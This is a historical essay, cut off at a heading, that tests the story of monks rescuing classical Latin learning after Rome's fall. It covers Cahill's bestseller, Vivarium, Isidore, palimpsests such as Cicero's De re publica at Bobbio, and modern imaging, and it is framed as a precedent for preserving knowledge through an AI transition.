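# Monasteries as refuges of learning after Rome, and whether closed communities could be backups in an AI transition

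## The rescue story and the terms needed to test it

In the fifth century AD the western half of the Roman Empire broke up, and kings of mostly Germanic origin divided its provinces among themselves. Nearly all the Latin literature read today survived the next thousand years in handwritten copies, and monks made a large share of them. These facts gave rise to a popular story that monasteries, above all those of Ireland, kept classical books and literacy alive while the rest of western Europe lost them, and later gave both back. Historians have been correcting parts of this story for more than a century.

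The rescue story matters outside medieval history because people use it as a precedent. One proposal is that communities set apart by their values could carry human knowledge and practices through an AI transition, the period in which AI takes over much of the work, teaching and decision-making that people now do. How well the precedent supports this proposal depends on what the monasteries held, what protected them and who later drew on them.

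### What ended in the West

The political events are fairly clear. Vandals and Alans crossed Gaul on their way to Spain between 406 and 409, and a Gothic kingdom took shape around Toulouse from 418. The Vandals later seized the North African provinces, whose taxes had helped pay for the western army. In 476 a general in Italy deposed the last emperor there. The eastern half of the empire, governed from Constantinople, survived, and in the sixth century it fought a long and ruinous war to retake Italy.

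At the start of this period, a well-read Roman still had plenty to read. *Learning and Literature till the Death of Bede*, an older survey, cites the writer Macrobius, whose *Saturnalia* draws on abundant earlier literature, much of it on religion and antiquities. In *The Fall of Rome*, a dialogue between two Oxford historians, Bryan Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather describe what was lost afterwards. Ward-Perkins, who works mainly from archaeology, argues that Rome had spread comfort and sophisticated goods well beyond a tiny elite, and that material life in the West then fell back to a level he calls prehistoric. Inscriptions, painted signs and graffiti covered Pompeii, and he finds no western settlement where everyday writing was as widespread for many centuries after the fall. Heather's point is more relevant to books. The imperial bureaucracy had offered many jobs to men who knew a particular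 kind of Latin well, and when it disappeared, so did those jobs and the schooling that led to them.

Historians disagree about whether to call this a collapse or a transformation. Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, argues for a collapse, a time of horror and dislocation that destroyed a civilization. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) treats the centuries on either side of 476 as one long period of religious and cultural invention, and does not see the end of the western emperors as the turning point. Walter Goffart, who studies how barbarian groups settled inside the empire, thinks that Roman authorities arranged much of the settlement themselves through the tax system. His best-known line, as repeated in the magazine Chronicles, is that the fall was "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand." The review essay *Rome's Fall and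 Europe's Rise* (2007) suggests that the two camps disagree partly because those who see a collapse rely on economic and material evidence from the West, while those who see a transformation rely on religious and literary evidence, much of it from the East. It finds weaknesses on both sides. Written sources describe the Gothic settlement of about 418 as the imperial government's own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with an account of pure invasion, while the first reference work on "Late Antiquity" in Brown's broad sense nearly left the West out. The disagreement matters less than it might for the fate of Latin books, because a peaceful change of rulers would have closed the same careers as a violent one.

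### How a text survives when scribes copy it by hand

Before printing, the only way to make another copy of a book was to write it out by hand from an existing manuscript, called the exemplar. Every manuscript eventually perishes, so a text survived only if someone copied it before its last manuscript was lost, and others kept copying it until a printer obtained a manuscript.

The usual Roman book was a roll of papyrus. Workers in Egypt cut the stem of the papyrus reed into strips, pressed two crossed layers into a sheet, and glued the sheets end to end. One roll held roughly one "book" of a long work, so a full copy of Livy's history of Rome, in 142 books, took about 142 rolls. Papyrus has lasted two thousand years in the dry ground of Egypt, but few rolls lasted more than a few centuries in the damp of western Europe.

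Between the second and fifth centuries, readers switched from the roll to the codex, the book of folded and sewn pages still in use. Its makers came to prefer parchment, the skin of a calf, sheep or goat, which they soaked in lime, scraped and dried under tension. Parchment can last well over a thousand years. It was also expensive, because a large Bible took several hundred skins, and an owner short of material might scrape off an old text and write something more useful in its place. Works that nobody thought worth copying from roll to codex stayed on papyrus and were lost when it rotted.

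In the early Middle Ages, much of the copying took place in a scriptorium, which could mean either the place in a monastery or court where scribes worked or the scribes as a group. A scribe could spend months on a long book, so someone had to decide that a text deserved the labour and the animal skins needed for parchment. Fire and war destroyed many manuscripts. Indifference was just as dangerous, because no one made new copies while old ones were still being lost to damp, mice and the reuse of parchment.

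Scribes also made mistakes, and the next scribe usually copied them. Modern editors use these shared errors to sort manuscripts into families. Some misreadings can even reveal the script of a lost exemplar, since each script has letters that a scribe unfamiliar with it easily confuses. An editor may conclude from such errors that the surviving copies of a text descend from an Insular manuscript, one in the script of early medieval Ireland and Britain. This is useful evidence of who passed the text on, though the script alone often doesn't show whether the scribe was Irish or English.

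### What counts as learning

Much of the debate about Irish monks has been about words. Michael Herren, in *Classical and Secular Learning Among the Irish Before the Carolingian Renaissance*, blames much of the confusion on a "certain fuzziness" and separates classical learning from secular learning. Classical learning is the direct study of the best Greek and Roman literature, up to about the second century AD. Secular learning covers the non-theological subjects, roughly the liberal arts plus geography and some natural science, as early medieval readers received them from late Roman handbooks.

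The two had gone together in antiquity but later separated. Bede, the great scholar of early eighth-century Northumbria, could write a treatise on figures of speech without reference to classical literature. He quoted Virgil some seventy-eight times in his grammatical works, but Herren reports that seventy-one of those quotations also occur in surviving handbooks. Herren adds that the historian Peter Hunter Blair, who thought Bede had no direct knowledge of Virgil, attributed the rest to handbooks now lost. Herren wonders how strict a proof one can reasonably demand. Still, the figures show why a quotation in a monk's work is weak evidence that he had the book it came from.

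Herren also identifies a confusion about place and date. Because Irish scholars took part in the ninth-century revival of classical studies on the Continent, many writers assumed that the Irish already had the classical texts at home. The scholars might equally have first read those texts abroad.

### What makes a place a refuge

Ecologists call a place a refuge, or refugium, when a species survives a bad period there and later spreads from it again. The standard examples come from the last ice age. While ice and tundra covered northern Europe, oaks, hedgehogs and brown bears survived in parts of Iberia, Italy and the Balkans, and their descendants moved north when the climate warmed. But survival did not guarantee a return. The meadow grasshopper survived in both Italy and the Balkans, but the Alps blocked the Italian populations from spreading north, and grasshoppers from the Balkans colonized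 northern Europe.

For books and skills, the definition gives three questions to ask of any monastery, court or library credited with a rescue: Was the book or skill held there? Was the place shielded from what destroyed that book or skill elsewhere? Did it spread again from there?

Holding a text, shielding it and spreading it each require different evidence. To show that a monastery held a text, a historian needs a surviving manuscript, an old library list, or a quotation that cannot have come from a handbook. Whether the monastery shielded the text depends on the danger. The sea could protect an island's books from an army marching through Gaul, but not from damp or from monks who saw no point in copying pagan poets. To show that the monastery spread the text, a historian must show that later manuscripts descend from the ones it held, and the inherited mistakes of scribes are often the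 best guide. A monastery might hold a rare text safely for centuries and still contribute nothing if every later copy came from somewhere else.

### The career of the rescue story

Writers have long praised early Ireland as a home of learning. Samuel Johnson, in an eighteenth-century letter to the Irish antiquary Charles O'Conor, called the country "the School of the West". The most colourful version of the idea that classical studies escaped there from a ruined Continent came from Ambroise Firmin-Didot, a French publisher and book collector. He wrote in his 1875 book on the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius that Greek culture, banished from the western Continent, "sought refuge further away on the island which had escaped the Roman conquest". In his account, the Druids had already brought learning over from Gaul, and the Irish went on reading ancient literature after they became Christians.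 He thought their natural mysticism drew them to Plato, so that Greek became one of the foundations of their teaching.

Berschin, in *Early Byzantine Italy and the Maritime Lands of the West*, quotes this passage as an example of "one of the most tenacious of modern legends" about the Middle Ages, and adds that Firmin-Didot was putting into good prose what others had already written. An early correction came in 1905, when Maurice Roger, working from manuscripts, set a more sober standard. In 1912 Mario Esposito reviewed the sources cited as evidence that Greek was known in Ireland, and concluded that there was almost no serious evidence of Greek or classical knowledge there before about 800.

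Meanwhile, specialists in Celtic studies were developing a stronger version of the story. In 1910 Heinrich Zimmer proposed that fleeing scholars had reached Ireland through its wine trade with Aquitaine, in south-western Gaul. According to the summary in *Learning in Ireland in the Sixth through the Eighth Centuries* (2022), he held that large numbers of them made the crossing and brought late Roman Christian learning to the Irish.

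Kuno Meyer took this further in a lecture in Dublin in September 1912, the year of Esposito's negative verdict. In *Learning in Ireland in the Fifth Century and the Transmission of Letters*, Meyer (1913) asked who had taught the Irishmen who founded famous schools early in the sixth century. They must have had teachers in the fifth, but it can hardly have been Saint Patrick who taught them, since his Latin was that of an ill-educated man. Meyer's answer relied on one sentence, which Zimmer had noticed, in a twelfth-century manuscript at Leiden. The scribe interrupts a list of Latin words to report that "all the learned men on this side of the sea fled away" from the Huns and the other invaders of the empire. They went overseas, to "Hiberia" and wherever else they could, and greatly advanced the learning of the people there.

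Meyer started from Zimmer's conclusion that the original of the note was written in western Gaul in the sixth century. Zimmer based this partly on its spelling and partly on its tale of the Huns, which comes from Jordanes, a historian who wrote about 550. "Hiberia" ought to mean Spain, but Meyer argued that nobody in Gaul would have called Spain overseas, so he read the word as a slip for Hibernia, Ireland. He used the dates of the invasions to place the flight in the first two decades of the fifth century. Patrick complains in his *Confession* of learned "rhetoricians" who do not know God, and Meyer identified these as the refugees. He also suggested that Bordgal, a place in West Meath, preserved the name of Bordeaux, and he was sure the refugees had brought their books.

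This account depends heavily on one sentence. The manuscript was written about six centuries after the date Zimmer and Meyer gave the note, and even by their dating, the note's author wrote more than a hundred years after the flight. Ireland's name appears in the note only by emendation. Meyer conceded that no early Irish record mentions the refugees as such, which he attributed to the lack of records from that time, and that he could only surmise their later careers. Zimmer had also given much weight to Virgilius Maro, an eccentric grammarian whom he took for a fifth-century Gaul with a following in Ireland. Herren dates Virgilius to the middle of the seventh century and treats him as evidence of learning in Ireland itself. According to *Learning in Ireland in the Sixth through the Eighth Centuries*, scholars have since "tempered to the extreme" what Meyer claimed, although they still debate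 the extent of classical learning in early Ireland.

Hugh Graham, a professor of education in Minnesota, told the story more carefully in *The Early Irish Monastic Schools* (1923). He called the Irish schools the "great connecting link" between Graeco-Roman culture and the Renaissance, but said explicitly that they had played "a leading part" in preserving letters and were not the only means of doing so. He was less cautious about the origins of Irish learning. To show that the Irish had books before Saint Patrick, he cited Aethicus, a traveller who said he had spent time in Ireland examining them. Graham placed Aethicus in the fourth century or earlier. Herren puts him in the middle of the eighth century and thinks he was probably Irish himself.

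The belief lasted among scholars too. Herren quotes F. J. E. Raby, who in 1957 thought it reasonable to assume that a clever student at the monastery of Bangor in the sixth century could read the best classical poets, and Ludwig Bieler, who in 1971 suggested that the Irish had studied Horace from the sixth century onwards. Herren found six supports for such statements: the high reputation of Irish learning abroad, the work of Irish scholars on classical texts from the ninth century, scattered quotations in earlier writers, a supposed command of classical metre, some accomplished poems under the name of the missionary Columbanus, and the Leiden note. The art historian Kenneth Clark brought a related picture to a mass audience in *Civilisation*, his 1969 television series and book. He said that western Christianity survived for almost a hundred years by clinging to places like Skellig Michael,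 a rock in the Atlantic off the Irish coast.

### Cahill's version and its reception

Most people who know the story today know it from Thomas Cahill's *How the Irish saved civilization*. Cahill was director of religious publishing at Doubleday, which published the book in March 1995. In the introduction, he claims that as the empire fell, barbarians looted the Roman cities and burned books, while the Irish, for whom reading and writing were still new, "took up the great labor of copying all of western literature", or all of it that they could get. In his account, their scribes passed Greco-Roman and Judeo-Christian culture on to the peoples who had settled in the ruins, and Irish monks then went to the Continent and "single-handedly refounded European civilization" there. Without them, he writes, the world that followed would have had no books.

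Later in the book, Cahill narrows this claim considerably. He accepts that the Hebrew Bible would have survived without the Irish, in scattered Jewish communities. So would the Greek Bible and much of Greek literature, which were safe enough in Byzantium, the continuing eastern empire. Firmin-Didot, by contrast, had described Plato's works as finding safety in Ireland. Cahill still maintains that Latin literature "would almost surely have been lost without the Irish", and that the peoples of Europe would hardly have developed great literatures in their own languages without the Irish example.

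If the narrower claim is true, the answer to all three questions about a refuge is yes. On this account, the Irish held the Latin books, the barbarians who were burning books elsewhere did not reach them, and the missions carried the books back. *How the Irish Saved Civilization Reader's Guide*, which Cahill's publisher issued under his name, similarly asks reading groups to discuss isolation as "a protective force".

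Cahill also argued that readers had not heard this story before because Protestant Englishmen and Americans had written most of the history taught in schools, and had overlooked a contribution that was both Celtic and Catholic. He added that historians who specialised in either the ancient or the medieval world had neglected the transition between the two. This may explain a gap in the schoolbooks, but it is not evidence of what Irish monks copied. Cahill did not present the book as a monograph. In *How the Irish Saved Civilization*, an interview for the magazine *Irish America*, Patricia Harty (1996) told him that the book's title verged on the unserious and asked whether it was serious. "Well, it is and it isn't," he said; he had tried to tell an Irish story in an Irish way.

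Harty reported that by the spring of 1996 the book was in its twelfth printing and had sold more than 100,000 hardbacks. It stayed on the *New York Times* bestseller list for nearly two years and sold about two million copies, according to History News Network's *Thomas Cahill, Popular and Scholarly Historian of Ireland, Dies at 82*.

General reviewers mostly liked the book. Publishers Weekly (1995) called it scholarly and cheeky, and summarized its thesis as a claim that the Irish copied almost all of Western classical poetry, history, oratory and philosophy. Kirkus Reviews found it delightful, but noted that Cahill gives only his last fifty pages to the crucial period between the seventh and ninth centuries. That is little space for a book whose thesis is about copying, since most of the copying and carrying of texts would have had to happen in those centuries. A short notice in the Los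 Angeles Times (1996) praised the storytelling but said Cahill's enthusiasm for all things Irish and Catholic had kept him from appreciating the breadth of classical culture. Years later, *The Rise and Fall of Christian Ireland*, an article in the magazine *History Ireland*, still granted that the book had "an element of truth".

Richard Bernstein reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in April 1995 and called it a small treasure, whatever scholars might find when they evaluated its claims. Two years later, Lisa Bitel, a historian of early medieval Ireland, evaluated those claims in *The Catholic Historical Review* and wrote that she could not begin to list all the book's "misread texts, over-simplified historical constructs, and biases".

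## Books copied, neglected and erased in Italy, Spain and Gaul, 500 to 750

A monastery could only rescue books that still existed when its monks began to collect them. In *Scribes and Scholars*, a guide to how Greek and Latin texts reached modern readers, Reynolds and Wilson (1991) think that much of the earliest Latin writing had probably disappeared by around 500, but that a reader in Italy could still find works by most Latin authors.

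Their evidence comes partly from the books themselves. Late Roman manuscripts or fragments survive for Plautus, Terence, Virgil, Ovid, Lucan, Juvenal, Livy, Sallust, Cicero and both Plinys, among others. It also comes from sixth-century writers who used texts that are now lost or incomplete. John Lydus, in Constantinople, had fuller copies of Seneca's *Natural Questions* and Suetonius's *Lives of the Caesars* than the ones that survive. In Africa, Fulgentius cited passages of Petronius that are now lost. Martin, bishop of Braga in what is now Portugal, plagiarized a work of Seneca that cannot have survived long after his death.

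These books were in what remained of the great private libraries, in church collections at Rome, Ravenna and Verona, and increasingly in monasteries. Italy also still had people who could make good books. The book trade produced luxury copies of Virgil until the end of the fifth century, and the best monastic books of the sixth show no decline in craftsmanship. A lack of texts or skill therefore does not explain why the copying of classical authors stopped.

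### Two centuries with almost no new copies

The surviving manuscripts of Virgil, Rome's national poet, show the break in copying most clearly. *The Survival of Classical Texts* (2006), a short blog essay, quotes L. D. Reynolds's count of the sixteen that survive from late antiquity and the early Middle Ages. Six date from the fourth century, five from the fifth, three from around 500, and the next from the late eighth century. Reynolds compared the history of the Latin classics to an hourglass, with its narrow waist between about 550 and 750.

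Other authors fared no better on the Continent. Reynolds and Wilson list scraps of two sixth-century manuscripts of Juvenal and remnants of one each of Pliny the Elder and Pliny the Younger. At least two of these four date from early in the century, before the gap begins. They list only a fragment of Lucan from the seventh century and nothing from the early eighth.

The most likely explanation for the lack of seventh-century copies of Virgil is that scribes made hardly any. Much has perished, but damp and fire would have destroyed Christian books as readily as Virgil, and a great many biblical and liturgical manuscripts and works by the Church Fathers survive from the same two centuries. A later prejudice against pagan authors would not explain the lack either, because later owners kept copies of Virgil from the fourth and fifth centuries.

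Richard Rouse, a historian of manuscripts quoted at length in History of Information's *At the Beginning of the Dark Ages Production of New Manuscripts Essentially Ceased*, thinks that people exaggerate physical destruction. Rome had always lost books to fire, but between 400 and 600 the customers disappeared too. The senatorial class, which had bought most of the books, shrank and became a class of churchmen, who had their own small workshops. Without a market, commercial book production ended.

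Rouse adds that people went on using the old books. He compares them to Roman coins, which the new kingdoms clipped into smaller change because they minted little precious metal of their own. When the English abbot Benedict Biscop went to Rome to buy books in the 670s, he found them easily, but they were already a century or two old.

This explains the end of the book trade, but not what the churchmen chose to copy in their own workshops. Reynolds and Wilson point to an unease about pagan literature, which still far surpassed anything Christians had written in Latin and which many Christians saw as a threat to morals and doctrine. Lay buyers no longer paid for copies of Virgil, and the scribes who still had work gave priority to other books. For two hundred years readers relied on the books they had inherited, and the supply shrank as those books fell apart.

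### Cassiodorus's plan at Vivarium

Cassiodorus, a Roman aristocrat born in the 480s, did have a plan for books. He spent his career in Italy as a minister and letter-writer for the Gothic kings. In the 530s he and Pope Agapetus tried to raise money for a school in Rome with salaried Christian teachers. In *Institutiones*, his guide to study, he says he was grieved that secular authors were taught everywhere while Scripture had no public teachers. So at the start he thought secular learning was doing too well, and he was not trying to rescue it.

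War ended the project when the armies of the eastern emperor Justinian invaded Italy. Rome changed hands five times, and Cassiodorus spent years in Constantinople. He returned in about 554, aged about sixty-five, to his family's estates at Squillace in the far south. The monastery there took its name, Vivarium, from its fishponds.

*Vivarium*, a chapter of James O'Donnell's biography of Cassiodorus, reviews what little is known about the monastery. The foundations of what was probably its main church measure about 20 metres by 12, which would suit a community of some 25 to 50 monks. Historians usually date the monastery to the 540s or 550s. O'Donnell speculates that Cassiodorus founded it as an ordinary religious house some twenty years earlier, and that the scholarly programme began only when he returned from Constantinople with a trunkload or two of manuscripts.

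Cassiodorus wrote the first version of the *Institutiones* in about 562 so that his monks would have a substitute for a living teacher after he died. The first book is an annotated reading list. It follows the nine volumes of the monastery's main Bible and describes the commentaries available on each part, including at least fifteen works on Genesis. It sometimes lists the cabinet where a work was kept.

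Cassiodorus also told his scribes that they were fighting the devil with pen and ink. He let them correct most texts by the rules of grammar, but they could alter Scripture only on the authority of good, old manuscripts. Where the theologian Origen strayed into error, Cassiodorus left the text whole and put a Greek sign meaning "unusable" in the margin. He had related short works bound together so that they would not be lost, and he had scholars translate Greek books that his monks could not read.

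All this amounts to a serious system for keeping books in good order, but few of the books were classical. The only classical works that Reynolds and Wilson can place on his shelves with certainty are these:

- Cicero's *De inventione*, a handbook of rhetoric
- Quintilian, on the training of an orator
- Columella, on farming
- a work by Seneca on the shape of the world, now lost
- a treatise on logic under the name of Apuleius
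- some Aristotle
- a number of technical works

They find no poets, although Cassiodorus had grown up reading poets and quoted them. He kept pagan authors' works as teaching manuals. The second book of the *Institutiones* summarizes the seven liberal arts, from grammar to astronomy, and O'Donnell notices how grudging Cassiodorus is about them. Cassiodorus writes that secular studies should not be shunned, mainly because they help a monk understand the Bible.

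Cassiodorus's *Institutiones* devotes one book to Christian learning and one to secular learning. An article by the historian Violet Moller for the Hellenic Society (2020) admiringly describes it as an attempt to combine the two in one harmonious curriculum. That description fits the work's structure, but his library held far more books by the Church Fathers than by pagan authors, and he was explicit that secular learning served Christian learning.

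Around 580, in his ninety-third year, Cassiodorus was working on a commentary when his monks at Vivarium began to clamour for something more basic, asking what use it was to know the thoughts of the ancients if they had no idea how to write them down. So he compiled a spelling book from the works of Roman grammarians, which must have been within easy reach. In *Old Age and Afterlives*, another chapter of the biography, O'Donnell takes this as a measure of how far standards had fallen, or of how low they had always been. The job was fairly mechanical, but apparently nobody else at Vivarium could do it. Cassiodorus was no longer up to it himself. He gives one derivation and spelling for the Latin word for "daily", and about ten pages later he gives a different derivation and the opposite spelling.

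O'Donnell adds that no pupil of Cassiodorus is known to have had a career independent of him. The last definite trace of the monastery is in the letters of Pope Gregory the Great, who was settling a dispute between it and the local bishop in 598. It seems to have closed soon afterwards.

Isolation protected Vivarium well. In the war between the Goths and Justinian, the armies kept to the west coast, and the Lombards, who entered Italy in 568, never quite reached Squillace. On the second of the three questions about a refuge, whether it was shielded from what destroyed books elsewhere, Vivarium did about as well as anywhere in Italy. It failed because it had too few people. It depended entirely on one learned man, and its remoteness may have deterred recruits as well as soldiers.

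The Vivarium books that can be traced seem to have gone mostly to Rome, perhaps to the pope's library at the Lateran, and later popes gave them away. Scholars once thought that Vivarium's library went north to Bobbio, a monastery that the Irish missionary Columbanus founded near the Apennines in 614, and formed the core of its collection. The theory was attractive because it linked the most famous Roman book collector of the age to a famous Irish foundation. O'Donnell calls it "totally exploded", and Reynolds and Wilson agree that it was discredited long ago.

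One of the great Vivarium Bibles reached Northumbria. According to Moller's article, the English abbot Ceolfrith bought it in 679, when the defunct monastery's library was being sold off. O'Donnell thinks the collection left Squillace much earlier, but admits that the circumstances are obscure. The known descendants of Vivarium's books include no classical text, although people remember the monastery for preserving the classics. Its Christian and historical works did spread. The Latin version of the Jewish historian Josephus, which Cassiodorus commissioned, survives in 171 manuscripts.

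This small collection should not be treated as typical. Reynolds and Wilson point out that it is the only sixth-century library whose contents are known, and that Italy must have had others with much better holdings in the classics, but nobody wrote a guide to them.

### A rule for monks and an encyclopedia

Benedict of Nursia founded the monastery of Montecassino, between Rome and Naples, in about 529, and wrote the Rule that came to govern most western monasteries. He did not share Cassiodorus's interest in scholarship. His Rule set aside time each day for reading as a spiritual exercise, but did not mention copying books. Benedict drew much of the Rule from an older and harsher one by an unknown author, called the "Master", and O'Donnell thinks his gift was for moderation.

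Yet in the long run Benedict did more for books than Cassiodorus. Monks had to read every day under his Rule, so they needed books, and Reynolds and Wilson add that because Benedict neither required nor forbade scholarship, later abbots were free to encourage it. His form of monastic life could also survive the loss of his own monastery. Montecassino was destroyed and abandoned in 581, about the time Cassiodorus died, but communities elsewhere could still follow the Rule. Cassiodorus seems to have left no such rule, and his reading list was most useful to people who already had the books.

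In Spain, Isidore, bishop of Seville until his death in 636, preserved learning by summarizing it. His *Etymologies* is an encyclopedia that covers subjects from angels to the parts of a saddle. Much of it explains things by the supposed origins of their names, often absurdly. Scribes most often copied the first three books, which cover the liberal arts. The work spread across Europe at a speed that Reynolds and Wilson call phenomenal for the period.

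Bishop Isidore had read less classical literature than the range of his writing suggests. With a few exceptions, he quoted classical authors second-hand from commentators and compilers, and in public he could be hostile to pagan writing. The Church Fathers had scattered bits of pagan poetry and science through their theology. Isidore picked these out and put them back under their old secular headings, rebuilding the framework of ancient education from Christian books.

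In Herren's terms, Isidore preserved secular learning but very little classical learning. A reader of the *Etymologies* could learn what the Romans had thought about the stars or the rules of grammar without reading Virgil. This was enough for many purposes, and the book cost far less than a library. But readers cannot reconstruct a source from a summary, so if every manuscript of Livy had perished, nobody could have recovered his text from Isidore.

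### How and why scribes erased books

While the old books went uncopied, people erased some of them and wrote new texts on the pages. A manuscript reused in this way is called a palimpsest. The practice was older than parchment books. Jost Gippert quotes a letter in which Cicero teases the lawyer Trebatius for writing to him on reused papyrus. Cicero praises his thrift but wonders what the sheet could have held that was less worth keeping than Trebatius's letter. He trusts that Trebatius has not been erasing Cicero's letters to write his own.

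To reuse a parchment book, a scribe took it apart into sheets and washed, scraped or rubbed off the ink. Wet parchment wrinkles as it dries, so a medieval recipe recommends dusting the sheets with flour, drying them under a press, and then smoothing them with pumice and chalk until they are white again. The scribe could then rule new lines, write his text and fold the sheets into a new book, often in a different order. If one old book did not provide enough parchment, he used several. A manuscript at the Swiss abbey of St Gall, which specialists call the king of palimpsests, contains leaves from as many as ten earlier books.

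The process usually left faint traces of the first text in the skin, so it matters whether someone wanted to destroy the words or only to reuse the parchment. Declercq (2013), in *Habent sua fata libelli et acta*, a study of deliberate destruction in the Middle Ages, notes that people who wanted to suppress a text burned it. He cites a count of more than 220 occasions between 492 and 1515 when church authorities burned books or had them burned. Some 85 per cent fall after 1200, when inquisitors were pursuing heresy, leaving about thirty for the seven centuries before. Most of the books were works the authorities thought heretical or magical. Burning by the Church therefore accounts for very little of the loss of Latin literature between 500 and 750.

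Erasure was much more common. *Bound to be Rebound* (Ammirati 2023), a study of how early bookmakers recycled manuscripts, uses the main catalogue of Latin manuscripts from before the ninth century. Of its 2,047 entries, 287 are palimpsests. Another 262 are pieces that later craftsmen used in bindings, to stiffen covers or to stop the thread from tearing the pages. Eleven manuscripts are in both groups. About a quarter of the surviving early Latin manuscripts therefore exist today because somebody reused them. Reuse must have been more common than these figures show, since the catalogue cannot include an erased book whose second text has also been lost.

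Scribes erased books most often in the seventh and early eighth centuries. Palimpsests survive from many places, but according to Reynolds and Wilson most come from two monasteries founded by Columbanus, Luxeuil in Burgundy and Bobbio. This is hard to reconcile with Cahill's story of Irish monks who copied all the western literature they could get, because the two best-known Irish foundations on the Continent are also the best-documented places where scribes washed it off the parchment.

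Bobbio's founder was Irish, but its later scribes were not necessarily all Irish. Bobbio may also seem to have erased more books than other monasteries partly because so many of its manuscripts survive. If another monastery erased just as many and then burned down, the evidence would be lost.

Scribes erased copies of standard school authors, including Plautus, Terence, Virgil, Ovid, Lucan, Juvenal, Persius, Cicero, Livy, Sallust and Seneca. Three separate palimpsests contain erased works by Fronto, who taught the emperor Marcus Aurelius. Scribes also erased Christian works that were heretical or that they had in duplicate, so they were not singling out pagans. According to Trismegistos, a database of ancient texts, the scribe of one seventh-century book connected with Bobbio wrote Jerome's commentary on Isaiah over a sixth-century Bible in Gothic. Few people in Italy can have had a use for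 a Gothic Bible once the Gothic kingdom was gone. Among secular works, those of the old grammarians fared best, and scribes often copied them over other texts, because monks for whom Latin was a foreign language needed them.

Parchment was expensive, and these cases suggest that scribes reused it from books their communities no longer read. Some of these books may already have been in tatters when they reached the monastery.

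### Cicero underneath Augustine

The most famous example is Cicero's *De re publica*, a dialogue on the best form of government. Cicero set it in 129 BC, with the general Scipio Africanus the Younger and his friends as the speakers. Late in the fourth century or early in the fifth, two scribes made a handsome copy in large rounded capitals, with two columns to the page and only fifteen lines in each. Another reader soon corrected it, probably against a second manuscript.

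By the seventh century the book was at Bobbio. Németh writes in *Vatican Palimpsests Digital Recovery of Erased Identities* that within a hundred years of the monastery's foundation, someone gently washed the ink off about half of the volume, and a scribe copied part of Augustine's commentary on the Psalms onto the clean sheets. The monks recited all 150 psalms every week and could use Augustine's line-by-line explanation, but they had no daily use for Roman constitutional theory.

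Augustine's commentary filled three volumes, and the surviving manuscript is part of the last, covering Psalms 119 to 141. Németh thinks the rest of the Cicero may have been reused in parts of the set that are now lost, although the old book could also have been damaged and incomplete before anyone washed it.

The manuscript came to the Vatican Library in 1618 with others from Bobbio. Angelo Mai, a palimpsest specialist, recognised the lower text there in 1819. Before then, readers knew the work from quotations in other authors and from the *Dream of Scipio*, an episode from its last book that medieval scribes often copied separately. *Cicero Palimpsest* (2016) estimates that the 151 leaves contain about a quarter of the dialogue. Most of the first two books can be read, along with a smaller portion of the third and at most five leaves from the fourth and fifth.

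Reynolds and Wilson describe two similar cases. In the late sixth or early seventh century, a scribe erased Seneca's essay on friendship and his life of his father from a fifth-century manuscript and wrote part of the Old Testament over them. He used leaves from several classical books, including some manuscripts that Ammirati considers very important. In Gaul, at the turn of the seventh century, a scribe probably working at the abbey of Fleury on the Loire copied Jerome over a fifth-century manuscript of Sallust's *Histories*, the remains of which are now divided between Orléans, the Vatican and Berlin. As with *De re publica*, no complete manuscript of these works survives. Besides the erased leaves, readers have quotations in other authors and, for the *Histories*, four speeches and two letters in a ninth-century manuscript of excerpts.

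### Destruction and accidental survival

These cases can be read as showing that monasteries completed the loss of texts that began with the fall of the empire. Reynolds and Wilson come close to this view when they write that many texts which had escaped the disorder outside "perished within the walls of the monastery". The cases can also be read as showing that monks saved texts by accident, because they valued a book of psalms and, in keeping it, also kept the Cicero beneath it. Ammirati calls this "unconscious conservation".

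Modern technology has strengthened the case for accidental survival. Mai and other early scholars brushed chemicals onto the parchment to bring up the old ink, which worked for a while but did enormous damage. Today specialists use multispectral imaging. They photograph each page under many wavelengths of light, including some outside the visible range, and combine the images by computer until the erased text stands out. At St Catherine's Monastery in Sinai, a project that began in 2011 has recovered thousands of erased pages in eleven languages, according to *Twenty Years of Recovering Ancient Texts Long Considered Lost*, a 2026 conference abstract.

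Archaeology's *Multispectral Imaging Recovers Parts of an Ancient Scientific Text* (2023) reports that researchers have read about half of a Greek scientific work in a manuscript found in a northern Italian abbey library in the early nineteenth century. They attribute the work to the astronomer Ptolemy.

In March 2026, Sorbonne Université's *A page of the Archimedes Palimpsest rediscovered after more than a century* reported that the researcher Victor Gysembergh, while looking through digital archives for palimpsests, had found a missing leaf of the best-known Greek one, held in a museum at Blois. One side has a passage of Archimedes on the sphere and the cylinder, much of it still legible under a prayer text. A twentieth-century painting of the prophet Daniel covers the other side. CNRS's *Lost page of the Archimedes Palimpsest identified in Blois, central France* adds that Gysembergh hopes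 to begin imaging the painted side within a year.

In April the University of Glasgow announced that a team had recovered 42 lost pages of Codex H, a sixth-century copy of Saint Paul's letters. According to the Washington Times (2026), the breakthrough came when researchers discovered that someone had once re-inked the manuscript. The lost pages no longer exist, but the team read their "ghost" text from images of the leaves that remain. The words were already known, so the university stresses what the pages reveal about the habits of early scribes. Neither find adds a lost Latin author to those that Mai and his contemporaries uncovered.

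How much credit the monks deserve depends on what would have happened to the books if nobody had erased them. *Cicero Palimpsest* credits the recycling at Bobbio with preserving *De re publica* for modern readers. This is plausible, because nobody was copying the work, the volume may already have been falling apart, and an unread book in a damp climate was unlikely to last. But some fifth-century manuscripts survived unerased, and around the end of the eighth century Charlemagne's scholars began to look for such books and copy them. If the Cicero had stayed intact at Bobbio for another hundred years or so, one of them might have found it, and all the text it still held might have survived instead of about a quarter. The evidence does not settle which outcome was more likely for any single manuscript.

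The loss to medieval readers is easier to judge. Erasing a manuscript did little harm when other copies of the work survived, as they did for Virgil and Terence, but erasing the last copy took the text out of use. Bobbio kept the parchment of *De re publica* safe, but for at least eleven hundred years nobody there could read or copy the dialogue. Recovering it depended on scholars who knew what to look for and on methods that no seventh-century monk could have foreseen. Németh notes that scholars can almost never reassemble an erased book completely.

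## What Irish monks and scholars read and copied, 500 to 900

After 500, readers in Italy, Spain and Gaul relied on books left from the Roman world. Ireland had no such stock because no Roman army had ever occupied the island, and Latin arrived there only with Christianity, from the fifth century onwards. Every text had to come from overseas before an Irish monk could copy it.

When Herren published his survey in 1981, nobody had collected the quotations from classical authors in Irish writers before 800, or listed the grammars, encyclopedias and commentaries those writers used. He tested the six grounds for believing that the early Irish had classical learning, and concluded that genuine classical culture in Ireland before the Carolingian revival was "virtually non-existent". But he also found that the Irish were remarkably well supplied with the handbooks of secular learning.

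### Ireland's reputation abroad

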